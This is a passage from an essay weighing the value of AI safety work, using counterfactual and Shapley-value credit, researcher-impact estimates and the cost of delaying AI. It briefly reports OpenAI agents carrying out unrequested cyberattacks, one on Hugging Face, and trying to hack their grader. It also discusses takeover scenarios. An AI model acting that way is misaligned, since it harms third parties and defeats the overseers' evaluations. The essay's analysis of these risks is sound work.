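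Any estimate of how much such rules would lower the chance of a catastrophe is a guess, and he himself gives a reason for caution. Anthropic has found with its own voluntary safety policies that requirements written in advance are often the wrong ones. He thinks that with a fixed list, 95 percent of the compliance effort would very likely go to items that matter little, while some of the biggest dangers would be missed.

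Even if he is right that people together can greatly change the risk, one more person might change it very little. Two informal estimates of a single researcher's contribution appeared online in 2026.

#### An hour of research

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, the LessWrong post whose "5% reduction in risk" could mean two things, calculates a low case and a middle case.

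| Step | Low case | Middle case |
|---|---|---|
| Time until extinction | 30 years | 10 years |
| Years of life at stake | 83 billion | About 500 billion |
| Effect of the whole field's research | 1 percent chance of a 1 percent cut in risk | 50 percent chance of a 5 percent cut in risk |
| Years of life saved | 8.3 million | 12.5 billion |
| Researchers | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Length of the research effort | 20 years | 5 years |
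| Years of life saved per researcher per year | About 40 | About 1 million |

The low case counts only the 8.3 billion people alive today. It assumes that each has 40 years left and would lose the last 10 if extinction came in 30 years. The middle case assumes that each has 60 years left and would lose 50 of them, and it also counts the lives of people born between now and the extinction.

In the low case, a year of research saves about one life. The writer notes that this is slightly worse than giving £3,000 a year to charity, which Effective Altruism UK advertises as saving 1.2 lives. In the middle case, a donor would have to give £62.5 million a year to match one researcher. The middle estimate is about 25,000 times the low one, mostly because the assumed effect of the research is 250 times larger.

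The comparison here is with a world without any of the field's research. If extinction were certain without that research, a 5 percent cut in the risk would equal a cut of five percentage points, and the figure of 12.5 billion would be correct. But the estimate would then apply only to people who believe extinction is certain without the research.

The post also divides the field's total evenly among its members, which gives the average researcher's contribution. A newcomer probably adds less, because a field of 2,500 people has already taken many of the best opportunities. If every doubling of the field reduced the risk by the same amount, growing from 1,250 researchers to 2,500 would reduce it no more than growing from 10 to 20 did.

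#### One more career

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, an EA Forum post by a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, deals with this problem by removing only one person's career. The student was choosing between safety research and starting a business to give the profits away, and did much of the calculation with Anthropic's AI model, Claude. In the default, the rest of the field carries on, and other people would supply 70 percent of what the student would have contributed. The steps are roughly as follows:

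1. The student graduates in 2029 and can work for 3.6 years before AI reaches human level in about 2033. New researchers produce less than experienced ones, so this counts as 1.7 years of average work. The whole field's total is about 15,000 years.
2. Each doubling of the field's total work removes 5 percent of the risk. An extra 1.7 years is about 0.016 percent of a doubling, so it removes about 0.0008 percent of the risk.
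3. The chance of catastrophe is 0.75 percent. Taking 0.0008 percent of that, and then the 30 percent that nobody else would have supplied, lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 2 in 100 million.
4. About 90 billion lives are at stake, most of them in future generations. The student has already reduced this number for other causes of extinction and for a 50 percent chance that civilisation would recover. Multiplying it by the change in probability gives roughly 1,700 lives.
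5. GiveWell's top charities save a life for about $4,000, so the career is worth about $6.6 million in donations.

The post reports $13.6 million, about twice what these inputs give, so the student's calculator presumably includes a step that the text leaves out. The reported figure is equivalent to giving GiveWell's charities about $5.1 million a year over the career, after allowing for donations losing value as advanced AI approaches.

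In this estimate, the benefits of AI lower the value of the charitable alternative but add nothing to the lives that safety research saves. The student gives a 28.5 percent chance that AI arrives before long and goes well, ending most poverty and disease within a few years. A child whom a donor saves from malaria shortly before that would have been safe soon anyway, so the donation keeps only about a tenth of its value in those cases. Averaged over all cases, a donation is worth 74 percent of its face value. This treatment of the benefits agrees with Amodei's premise that many of them would come by default.

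In May 2026 the student added a correction saying that the post had wrongly attributed the 0.75 percent risk to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters whose 2022 estimate was 25 percent. The student couldn't say where the lower number had come from, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. At 25 percent, with everything else unchanged, the career would be worth 33 times as much, or about $450 million. The value rises in proportion to the risk because the student expressed the effect of research as a share of the risk.

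The share is just as important and less certain. The student took the 5 percent from a range that a forum commenter suggested, and says that nobody has measured it. If today's research turned out to be useless for controlling future systems, the value of the career would be close to zero whether the risk was 0.75 percent or 25 percent.

Safety work could also do harm. One reader replied that much past safety research had probably done so by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. To allow for this, the student proposed assuming a 90 percent chance that each doubling of the field cuts the risk by 10 percent and a 10 percent chance that it raises the risk by 10 percent. The expected cut is then 8 percent instead of 10, which reduces the value of the work by a fifth. If harm and benefit were equally likely, the expected value would be zero, however many lives were at stake.

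## The view that credit should be divided

Crediting safety work with the 5 units it adds and development with 75 gives a total of 80, but the actual gain is 75. People who want to divide the credit look for shares that add up to the actual gain.

The excess has a simple source. For two parties A and B, write v(A) for what A would achieve alone, v(B) for what B would achieve alone, and v(A, B) for what they achieve together. A's counterfactual value is v(A, B) − v(B), and B's is v(A, B) − v(A). Adding these and subtracting the real total leaves

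v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B),

which is the extra value that exists only because both take part. Either party would destroy this extra by leaving, so each of them counts all of it. It is positive when the parties are *complements*, meaning that each is worth more when the other is present. In the running example, it is 75 − 70 − 0, or 5. In the pessimistic variant, where development alone loses 10 units, it is 75 + 10 − 0, or 85. Safety work can then claim 85 and development 75, a total of 160 for a gain of 75.

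Credits can also add up to less than the total when the parties can replace each other. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at roughly the same time. If either had never lived, the other would still have invented it, so each has a counterfactual value of zero and nobody gets credit for calculus. Dividing every credit by the number of parties doesn't solve this problem, because both credits are already zero.

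Sempere worries mainly that giving each contributor full credit leads people to choose badly. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good. Projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If both donors give to P, each can truthfully claim 15 units, because P needed both gifts. If Alice funds Q and Bob funds R, each can claim only 10. Donors who look for the largest counterfactual claim may therefore choose P and produce 15 units when they could have produced 20. Splitting the credit for P equally gives each donor 7.5 units, which is less than 10, so Q and R look better.

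### The Shapley value

Sempere prefers a rule that comes from Lloyd Shapley's work in cooperative game theory, the mathematical study of what groups can achieve by acting together. It has five steps:

1. List the parties.
2. Estimate the value that every possible group of them would produce, including the group with nobody in it.
3. Write down every order in which the parties could join.
4. In each order, credit each party with the rise in value at the moment it joins.
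5. Average each party's credits over all the orders.

As a formula, with *n* parties in total, a party's Shapley value is the sum, over every group G that doesn't include it, of

[g! × (n − g − 1)! / n!] × [v(G with the party) − v(G)],

where *g* is the number of parties in G. The fraction in the first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly that group has joined before the party does.

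With only development and safety work there are two orders. The gains here are measured from the world without advanced AI.

| Order of joining | Development adds | Safety work adds |
|---|---|---|
| Development, then safety work | 70 | 5 |
| Safety work, then development | 75 | 0 |
| Average | 72.5 | 2.5 |

*Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) explains that when there are two parties, each keeps what it could achieve alone and they split the extra equally. Development keeps 70, safety work keeps nothing, and each gets half of the remaining 5.

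Because safety work achieves nothing alone, its share is always half its counterfactual value. The next table varies the chance of a good future without safety work and keeps the rest of the running example the same.

| Chance of a good future without safety work | Counterfactual value of safety work | Counterfactual value of development | Shapley value of safety work | Shapley value of development |
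|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 5 | 75 | 2.5 | 72.5 |
| 40 percent | 45 | 75 | 22.5 | 52.5 |
| 10 percent | 75 | 75 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 0 percent | 85 | 75 | 42.5 | 32.5 |

The third column gives one reason to divide credit. Removing development from a world that has safety work always lowers the total value by 75 units, so a developer's counterfactual value is the same whether its technology would have been fairly safe or would have killed everyone without that work. The Shapley value of development, by contrast, falls from 72.5 to 32.5 as development without safety work gets more dangerous. In the pessimistic variant, safety work gets the larger share.

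There are many ways to divide 75 units so that the shares add up. Sempere argues for this one from four properties:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Parties that would add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- It makes no difference who came first. The formal property behind this is linearity: if an analyst treats two independent projects as one, each party's share of the combined project is the sum of its shares in the two.
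- A party that adds nothing to any group gets nothing.

The Shapley value is the only rule with all four properties. Sempere expects the third to be the most controversial and defends it with a story about vaccination. In the first version, a government builds clinics that few people use, and then a charity sends parents reminders. In the second, the charity could have sent reminders all along, but they would have been pointless until the government built clinics. People are tempted to give all the credit for the extra vaccinations to the charity in the first version and to the government in the second. A rule that rewarded whoever came last would also encourage Alice to wait until Bob had paid, then claim all 15 units.

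The vaccination story has the same structure as the running example. In Sempere's invented figures, a state of 10 million people spends $60 million to vaccinate 30 percent of them, and a charity's reminders raise this to 35 percent for $100,000. The government gets credit for 3.25 million vaccinations at about $18 each, and the charity for 250,000 at 40 cents each. The charity's cost per vaccination is far lower even though it gets credit for only half the vaccinations it made possible. Safety work, like the reminders, could get a small share of the credit and still be very good value for money.

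### Who counts as a party

So far, AI development has been treated as a single party. Suppose that two labs are developing AI and that either could do it without the other. The value of every outcome stays the same. Each lab now has a counterfactual value of 0, because the other would develop AI anyway. The counterfactual value of safety work is still 5.

Three parties can join in six orders. Safety work adds 5 in the four orders where at least one lab joins before it, and nothing in the other two. Its Shapley value is therefore 20/6, or 3.33, which is a third more than the 2.5 it gets with a single developer, even though the safety work itself hasn't changed. Each lab gets 35.83, for a total of 71.67, compared with 72.5 for a single developer.

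With ten such labs, safety work would get 4.55. Sempere finds the same pattern in hiring. If a job produces 100 units of value and one qualified person applies, the employer and the applicant get 50 each. With three qualified applicants, the employer gets 75 and each applicant 8.33, including the two who don't get the job. (Sempere's figure of 85.71 for an employer with seven applicants is actually the figure for six; with seven it is 87.5.)

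Other ways of counting the parties move the share in other directions.

| Parties | Safety work's total share |
|---|---|
| One developer and one safety effort | 2.5 |
| Two labs, either of which is enough, and one safety effort | 3.33 |
| A chipmaker and a lab, both needed, and one safety effort | 1.67 |
| One developer, with safety research and safety regulation both needed | 3.33 |

*Shapley Values II* concedes that this is a defect. In its example, two charities rescue drowning puppies, one by pulling them out of the pond and the other by drying them. If they save 30 puppies, each gets credit for 15. If the second charity then sets up a separate organisation to supply the towels, each of the three gets 10, so the second charity and its offshoot together get 20. Sempere concludes that the rule encourages organisations to split up. This is true when the organisations all need one another,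 but the two labs can replace each other and would gain 0.83 units by merging.

An analyst could prevent this by fixing a list of parties in advance, for instance by counting only individual people. Sempere is reluctant to do this, because organisations are convenient units and it isn't always clear what should count as an agent. *Shapley Values II* says that an ideal rule wouldn't need to distinguish between Newton and the apple that fell on him. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), an essay against sharing credit, raises the same difficulty as an objection. Because a person takes a share of the credit and a robot doesn't, paying a person $100 to deliver life-saving medicine would count for half as much as paying $100 for a robot to deliver it, even though the patient is equally well off either way.

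Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether development is more like the person or the robot. If companies are a party that might stay out, safety work gets 2.5. If development is certain to happen, safety work is the only party left, and with one party the Shapley value equals the counterfactual value of 5. Amodei's view that the development of AI is inevitable supports the second treatment, at least for someone whose decision doesn't influence the companies.

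### Parfit's rescue missions

The standard objection to dividing credit predates this debate. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argues against what he calls the share-of-the-total view, which holds that people who produce a benefit together should each count an equal part of it as their own. Carter reprints two of Parfit's cases in *Dilemmas*, a column for *Philosophy Now*.

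In the first, floodwater is rising around a hundred trapped miners, and the weight of four people on a platform will raise the lift that saves them. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people on your own, in which case a fifth person will take your place on the platform. On the share-of-the-total view, you should stay, because a quarter of the credit for a hundred lives is 25, which is more than 10. But the miners will be saved either way, so going would save ten more people.

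The second case has no fifth person. If you leave, the hundred die, but you could save fifty others on your own. Fifty is more than your share of the hundred, which is 25, so on the share-of-the-total view you should go, and fifty people are saved instead of a hundred.

Sempere replies that the Shapley value gets both cases right because it accounts for what you could do elsewhere. In the first case, your Shapley value is 28 if you leave and 26 if you stay. In the second, it is 62.5 if you join the rescue and 50 if you don't.

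These answers are correct, but dividing credit does little to produce them. In each case, your two options differ only in the value that the full group produces, and the formula divides that value by the number of parties. In the first case, leaving saves ten more people and there are five parties, so your Shapley value rises by 2. In the second, joining saves fifty more people and there are four parties, so it rises by 12.5. The option with the higher Shapley value is therefore the one with the higher total, and a rescuer could have compared the totals directly.

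*Shapley Values II* quotes a comment in which the philosopher Toby Ord describes a case where simple sharing still leads to the worse choice. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 to project P. Alice can complete P and produce 15 units, or fund Q and produce 10. Her half of the credit for P would be 7.5 units, so she funds Q, and the world loses 5 units. Ord suggests treating anyone whose decision is settled as part of the background and sharing credit only among people who are still deciding.

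Sempere answers that Ord's approach rewards people for committing early. If Bob knows that Alice will treat his choice as fixed, he can commit his money to a favourite charity and draw hers away from a better one. This is a fair concern when donors deal with each other repeatedly, but it doesn't show that Alice should abandon P on this occasion. She can also avoid the mistake using Sempere's own system if she includes what she could achieve alone. Alice could produce 10 units alone, Bob could produce none alone, and together they produce 15. Her Shapley value is therefore 12.5 if she completes P and 10 if she doesn't.

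Defenders of counterfactual value also have an answer to the original story about Alice and Bob. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* imagines that each of the four rescuers in Parfit's second case could save fifty people alone, or two hundred in total. It argues that counterfactual reasoning recommends the joint rescue only to someone who knows the others will join it regardless, and that this person is right to join. Likewise, Alice should give to P if Bob is certain to, and otherwise they should talk and fund Q and R. That seems right if both have good information. But if each merely expects the other to choose P, neither has a reason to switch alone, and they stay at 15. Talking would solve this even if neither knew about Shapley values.

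### Choosing and apportioning

The essay argues mainly against the philosopher Leif Wenar. He asked whether a donor deserves all the credit for saving a Malawian boy with a bed net, since other people invented the net and the boy's mother chose to trust the aid workers and use it. One reader replied that Wenar was asking how to share credit fairly, whereas Parfit's argument is about how to decide what to do. The same distinction settles much of the dispute about AI.

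A funder deciding what to do next needs the counterfactual value. Suppose a donor can pay for the safety work in the running example, which adds 5 units, or for an unrelated project that adds 3 whatever anyone else does. A donor who compares safety work's share, 2.5, with 3 will fund the wrong project and produce 2 fewer units of value. The full calculation, which includes the other project as what the donor could do alone, would give the right answer, but it requires the 5 and the 3, which the donor could have compared directly.

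Forum users have debated whether the credit for an outcome has to add up to 100 percent. A comment on saulius's 2019 post, *List of ways in which cost-effectiveness estimates can be misleading*, described an event that leads someone to take Giving What We Can's pledge to donate. The organisers, Giving What We Can and the new donor might each claim all the resulting good. Benjamin Todd replied that this double counting "can be fine", because the counterfactual effects of groups acting together needn't sum to 100 percent. He added that groups can also undercount. An organisation that does something another would have done anyway might put its impact at zero, forgetting that it freed the other to do something else. In 2022, Sempere replied in the thread that people whose credits exceed 100 percent should stop trying to maximise counterfactual value. Todd answered that Shapley values are one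 way of assigning credit to give people good incentives, but not obviously the best one.

Todd is right about choices, since nobody chooses by adding the claims together and an excess therefore does no harm. But a scheme that pays people for what they have already done needs shares that add up to the total value, as Shapley values do. A prize fund holding 75 units can't pay out 80, and in the pessimistic variant the claims on it would total 160. With two interchangeable labs, paying everyone their counterfactual value would cost only 5 units, and the labs would get nothing for a technology worth far more.

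Dividing credit also has advantages in assigning blame. Sempere imagines ten people who each copy GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and release it freely. Together they do 10 million units of damage, but any one release would have done the same amount. Each person can say that the other nine would have caused the damage anyway, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. The Shapley value assigns each of them 1 million units. An AI company makes the same excuse when it defends a reckless release by saying that its competitors would have done the same harm.

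Parfit wouldn't accept the excuse either, even though he rejects equal shares. He calls it another mistake in moral mathematics to think that if an act is right or wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that act matter. Petersson's *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* explains that Parfit relies mainly on cases where several acts are each enough to cause the harm, such as two people shooting the same victim at the same moment. Parfit thinks an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, so he can condemn all ten people without holding each responsible for a tenth of the damage.

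Paying people for their counterfactual impact would also be open to abuse. In another case from *Shapley Values II*, X kills someone whose life is worth 100 units, and Y brings the victim back. If Y was certain to do so, X's counterfactual impact is 0 and Y's is 100. The two could repeat this a hundred times and ask to be paid for a hundred lives. Their Shapley values are −50 and 50, so together they gain nothing. A fund that paid for AI risks averted would face this problem if the same company could create a risk and then be paid for removing it.

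The Shapley value still has faults as a standard of desert, because it ignores both effort and intentions. If a project needs two people, someone who only makes the phone call that starts it gets half the credit, the same share they would get if they also did half the work and paid half the cost. *Shapley Values II* recommends separating purposes such as coordinating, rewarding, punishing and dividing the proceeds, and admits that the Shapley value is imperfect for the social ones.

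Negotiation falls between choosing and apportioning, because the parties have to agree on a division before either acts. In 2014, GiveWell described a donor who planned to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worms. GiveWell thought SCI should receive $6 million in total, and the donor would have gone up to $8 million. If GiveWell took the gift into account, it would direct $1 million less to SCI, leaving the total at $6 million. If the donor kept quiet until the end of the season, the total would be $7 million. Each side therefore did best if the other committed first, which gave the donor a reason to hide the plan. Sempere's solution is to split the gain from cooperating. If the donor had no good alternative, SCI would get an extra $500,000 and GiveWell's preferred use would get the other $500,000, which is the compromise GiveWell had reached. A developer and a safety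 organisation could bargain in the same way over the 5 units in the running example, and an even split would give each of them 2.5.

### What the rule needs to know

An analyst can calculate the counterfactual value of safety work from two estimates, but calculating its Shapley value requires an estimate for every possible group of parties. Two parties form four groups, counting the empty one, and twenty parties form more than a million. Many of these groups will never exist, so nobody can check the estimates for them.

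Côté and Steuwer (2022) make this objection in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, a paper about aid, although they think the Shapley value is the right tool in principle. They criticize predicting what the next dollar will achieve from what the last one achieved, which fails when benefits come in lumps. Suppose two farmers want to move a rock that neither can lift alone. The first to arrive adds nothing and the second adds the entire benefit, though they work equally hard. A landowner who judged the value of hiring by what the first farmer added would never hire anyone. The Shapley value credits each farmer with half the benefit, and it is easy to calculate because everyone knows that the job takes two people.

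Campaigns against harmful customs are lumpy too, but nobody knows how many people they need. Footbinding in China lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up. Before that point, each family that abandoned the custom mostly harmed its own daughter's chances of marriage. Calculating the Shapley value requires knowing the tipping point. Côté and Steuwer argue that a charity working against such a custom can't know it in advance, and that past cases are too few and too different to reveal it.

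AI safety could have tipping points of its own. Suppose ten equally good teams do the safety work in the running example, and their work adds nothing until enough of them are at work, when it adds the full 5 units. The ten teams' combined Shapley value is only 0.45 if one team is enough, but 4.55 if all ten are needed. The work of all ten adds 5 units in both cases, so a funder deciding whether to support the whole field doesn't need to know the threshold.

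A funder deciding whether to support one more team needs to know how many teams are required, whichever method they use. Removing one of the ten teams loses the full 5 units if all ten are needed, and nothing if nine or fewer are enough. The lack of information that Côté and Steuwer describe is therefore at least as serious a problem for calculating a single team's counterfactual value as for calculating its Shapley value.

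They also concede that unreliable estimates of Shapley values "may reliably favour some programmes over others". This is true of the ten teams, because development gets between 70.45 and 74.55 of the 75 units wherever the threshold lies. Uncertainty about the chance of success without safety work matters more. If that chance is 0 percent instead of 80 percent and all ten teams are needed, safety work's share is about 77 units and development's is about −2.

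## The view that the benefits belong to development and delay counts against safety

Dividing the credit can leave safety work with a small share. On the fourth view, that share can be negative, because AI's benefits come from building AI and so belong to development, while a safety measure that delays advanced AI should be held responsible for the deaths AI might have prevented by arriving sooner.

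*The costs of caution*, an essay from the blog Planned Obsolescence, puts the number of deaths worldwide at about 150,000 a day, or 55 million a year. Advanced enough technology could, in some sense, prevent nearly all of them. The essay's writer still wants AI development to go a lot slower, but thinks the objection to slowing down should be fully discussed.

Some supporters of faster development call delay a harm, not just a missed benefit. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 2026 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, one supporter compares a government that blocks AI research to someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head. Another commenter replies that when a patient dies of cancer, the disease is to blame, not whoever slowed the research. Their disagreement matters for deciding who has done wrong, but the patient dies either way, so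 anyone comparing outcomes has to count the death.

### Barnett's case for speed

Matthew Barnett, who cofounded an AI startup, wants AI to arrive sooner. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) bases his case on the faster medical progress, much greater prosperity and wider choice of products that AI could bring to the billions of people alive today. When people ask him, as they sometimes do, why he doesn't look at the next few billion years instead, he replies that this question almost never comes up outside debates about AI.

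He thinks the benefits justify only a limited amount of risk. In an April 2024 entry in his forum thread, *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he writes that he probably wouldn't cure ageing if doing so raised the chance of human extinction by 40 percentage points. His position therefore depends on the risk being much lower than that, and the same entry gives his reasons for expecting good outcomes by default.

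He thinks it more likely than not that no single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. AIs with goals of their own would instead join society, campaign for legal rights, take jobs and earn property. Both sides gain from trade, so even these AIs could leave people better off. He compares them to genetically engineered humans. Such humans might be cleverer than everyone else, but he expects they would mostly work within existing institutions.

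He was also encouraged by GPT-4, then a leading model from OpenAI, because it seemed to behave ethically. It might have been pretending, but he found it more plausible that good behaviour carries over to new situations, as other properties of these models do. Judging work is usually easier than producing it, so people should be able to supervise an AI slightly smarter than themselves, then use it to help supervise the next one. One reader objected that when researchers tried a chain of this kind, it helped with chess puzzles but not with judging a chatbot's answers.

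Finally, Barnett expects governments to regulate AI strictly even without encouragement from safety advocates. He struggled to name a technology that society clearly regulates too little, though a reader suggested synthetic biology and experiments that make viruses more dangerous. If he is right, more campaigning mostly adds delay.

The evidence about AI behaviour has changed since 2024. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. The incident was far from a coup, so it does little to refute Barnett's first argument, but it weakens the second because these agents were far more capable than GPT-4 and behaved worse.

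Barnett's most unusual argument is that the future would still have some value after a catastrophe that left unaligned AIs in control. He expects such AIs to be conscious and to share many human moral concepts, and he sees the preference for human values over theirs as largely arbitrary. If that future were worth 40 units in the running example instead of 0, safety work would add 0.05 × (100 − 40) = 3 units instead of 5, before subtracting any loss from delay.

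### How much delay safety work can pay for

In the running example, safety work raises the chance of the good future from 80 to 85 percent and takes no time. Suppose it also delays that future by *t* years, and each year of delay costs 1 percent of the good future's value. The good future is then worth 100 − *t*, and the expected value with safety work is 0.85 × (100 − *t*). Safety work breaks even when this equals the 80 units that development would produce without it:

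85 − 0.85*t* = 80

The break-even delay is about 5.9 years, beyond which the world would be better off without the safety work. If each year of delay reduces the value by 10 percent, the equation becomes 85 − 8.5*t* = 80, and the break-even delay drops to about 0.6 years, or seven months.

More generally, if *p* is the chance of success without the safety work, *q* the chance with it, and *d* the share of the good future's value that a year of delay costs, then

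longest worthwhile delay = (1 − *p*/*q*) / *d*.

| Chance of a good future without and with safety work | Limit if a year costs 1 percent | Limit if a year costs 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 98 and 99 percent | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| 80 and 85 percent | 5.9 years | 7 months |
| 40 and 85 percent | 53 years | 5.3 years |

Someone as optimistic as Barnett might accept the first row, where safety work halves a 2 percent risk, which isn't enough to justify much delay. A pessimist who accepts the last row could support a delay of several years, even assuming the greater harm from delay.

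### Whose welfare counts

How much a year of delay matters depends mostly on whose welfare counts. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) counts everyone who could ever live. Very advanced technology could support an enormous population of happy people across the part of the universe that humanity can reach. Each year of delay means fewer of those lives are ever lived, which seems like a reason to hurry.

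Bostrom concludes that a standard utilitarian, who wants to maximise total welfare, should care much more about safety than about speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. He calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. The break-even formula gives a similar result. If the good future lasts a billion years, a one-year delay loses about a billionth of its value, so raising the chance of success from 80 to 81 percent justifies a delay of about 12 million years.

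This reasoning assumes that a catastrophe leaves the future nearly empty. An asteroid that killed everyone might do that, but an AI that took over could fill the galaxies. If Barnett is right that such AIs would have lives worth living, much of the value Bostrom wants to protect would survive. Barnett also disputes the weighting. He thinks morality "can be anything we want it to be", and he chooses to give people alive now substantial, though not overwhelming, weight.

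For someone who counts only people alive now, a year's delay loses far more than a billionth of the value. Bostrom's 2026 paper uses a figure of 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.75 percent of the world's population. If almost all the value of a good AI future for people alive now lies in surviving to see it, a year's delay initially reduces that value by about 0.75 percent, and the safety work in the running example could justify a delay of nearly eight years. But a person with a 10 percent chance of dying each year would accept a delay of only seven months.

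### Bostrom's model for people alive today

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates when people alive now would want superintelligence to arrive if they cared only about how long and how well they live. He leaves future generations for later work. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a heart patient. He prefers this to Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make, because the patient will eventually die without the operation.

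His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. He assumes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everybody, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If successful AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

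The 97 percent figure is easy to misread, because almost nobody has to choose between launching now and never launching. Bostrom's next model allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Expected remaining years of life for a launch after *t* years are

(1 − e^(−*mt*)) / *m* + e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *k*e^(−*rt*)) / *n*.

Here *m* is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5 percent), *n* is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), *k* is the initial risk of catastrophe, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The first term is the life a person can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best date for the launch is

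*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*k*(*m* + *r*) / (*m* − *n*)],

or immediately if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. The table gives some of his results.

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Initial risk 5 percent | Initial risk 20 percent | Initial risk 50 percent | Initial risk 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10 percent | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
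| 50 percent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90 percent | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays are warranted when safety research moves at a moderate pace, or when the initial risk is very high. Waiting achieves little if the research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast.

If the initial risk is 20 percent, as in the running example, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the first year of waiting reduces the risk by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people die during that year, and 80 percent of them would have lived through an immediate launch, so waiting also loses about 2 points. The gain and the loss are almost equal at the start, which is why the best delay is only eight months.

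But a death rate of 2.5 percent is more than three times the 0.75 percent implied by Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day. Most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now, so an average of 40 remaining years doesn't mean that one person in 40 dies every year. With 0.75 percent in the formula, the best delay rises from eight months to about 11 years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, but the corrected delay is still several years.

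Bostrom also tests other assumptions. With the same 20 percent initial risk and 10 percent yearly progress, valuing each future year 3 percent less than the one before it lengthens the best delay to 2.6 years. If life after AI is also twice as good as life now, the advice changes to launching at once. If people also value extra years less when they already have many, as most probably do, the best delay is 1.1 years. (Charles Jones's economic model of AI risk is similarly sensitive to how quickly extra consumption loses its value.)

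Medical progress without superintelligence could matter even more. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, they might sensibly wait 50 years for AI, because most of them would still be alive. One commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. The complaint is fair, because his main tables assume that it won't happen.

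The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose by launching early and less time to wait, so giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the delay. People in these groups may still disagree with launching early. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and hopes to reach 65, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in *Full speed ahead*, his response to Bostrom's paper. Bostrom allows for such disagreement, since people estimate the risk differently and may care about their grandchildren or future generations.

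### What a slowdown could buy

In Bostrom's models, delay does some good as well as harm, because it gives researchers time to reduce the risk. Amodei makes the same argument in his September 2026 essay, although the harm of delay is personal for him because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But AI is now speeding up the development of its own successors, and he fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He thinks companies should advance capabilities slowly enough for safety work to keep up, without halting training.

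Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time well. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would spend it on alignment, testing and research into what happens inside the models. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying the alignment of that year's models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models capable enough to teach researchers something useful.

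Suppose a two-year slowdown halved the 15 percent risk that remains in the running example, raising the chance of success from 85 to 92.5 percent. If each year of delay lowers the value of success by 1 percent, the expected value rises from 85 to about 90.7. At 2.5 percent a year, it rises to about 87.9. At 10 percent a year, it falls to 74, and even removing all the risk wouldn't make the slowdown worthwhile. Amodei doesn't say how large a reduction in risk he expects.

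Bostrom also thinks that time late in development is worth more. Once a system with human-level abilities exists, researchers can study it and use it in their work, so he expects a burst of safety progress. In his eight scenarios with different rates of progress, an initial risk of 20 percent justifies a pause of zero to 1.3 years at that stage. He summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some scenarios, it would be best to speed up development beforehand to reach this productive period sooner.

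Bostrom lists many ways an actual pause could go worse than the model assumes. For example, it might come too early and discredit later pauses, or push development into secret military programmes. Computing power could also keep growing during the pause and cause a sudden jump in capability afterwards, and a temporary ban could become permanent. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, raises a different concern, that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept larger risks than humanity as a whole should. Safety techniques might persuade them to launch sooner, which would offset some of the techniques' benefit.

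Amodei (2026) still calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a follow-up published in November. He believes the right choices can make the risks very small. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* complains that he asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland (2026), presenting the views of the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China.

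Whether such a long slowdown is worthwhile depends on the starting risk. If each year of delay loses 1 percent of the benefits, a ten-year delay has to raise the chance of success to at least 89 percent if it starts at 80, or to at least 44 percent if it starts at 40. A pessimist therefore needs much less evidence that the extra time would help.

### Safety work that causes no delay

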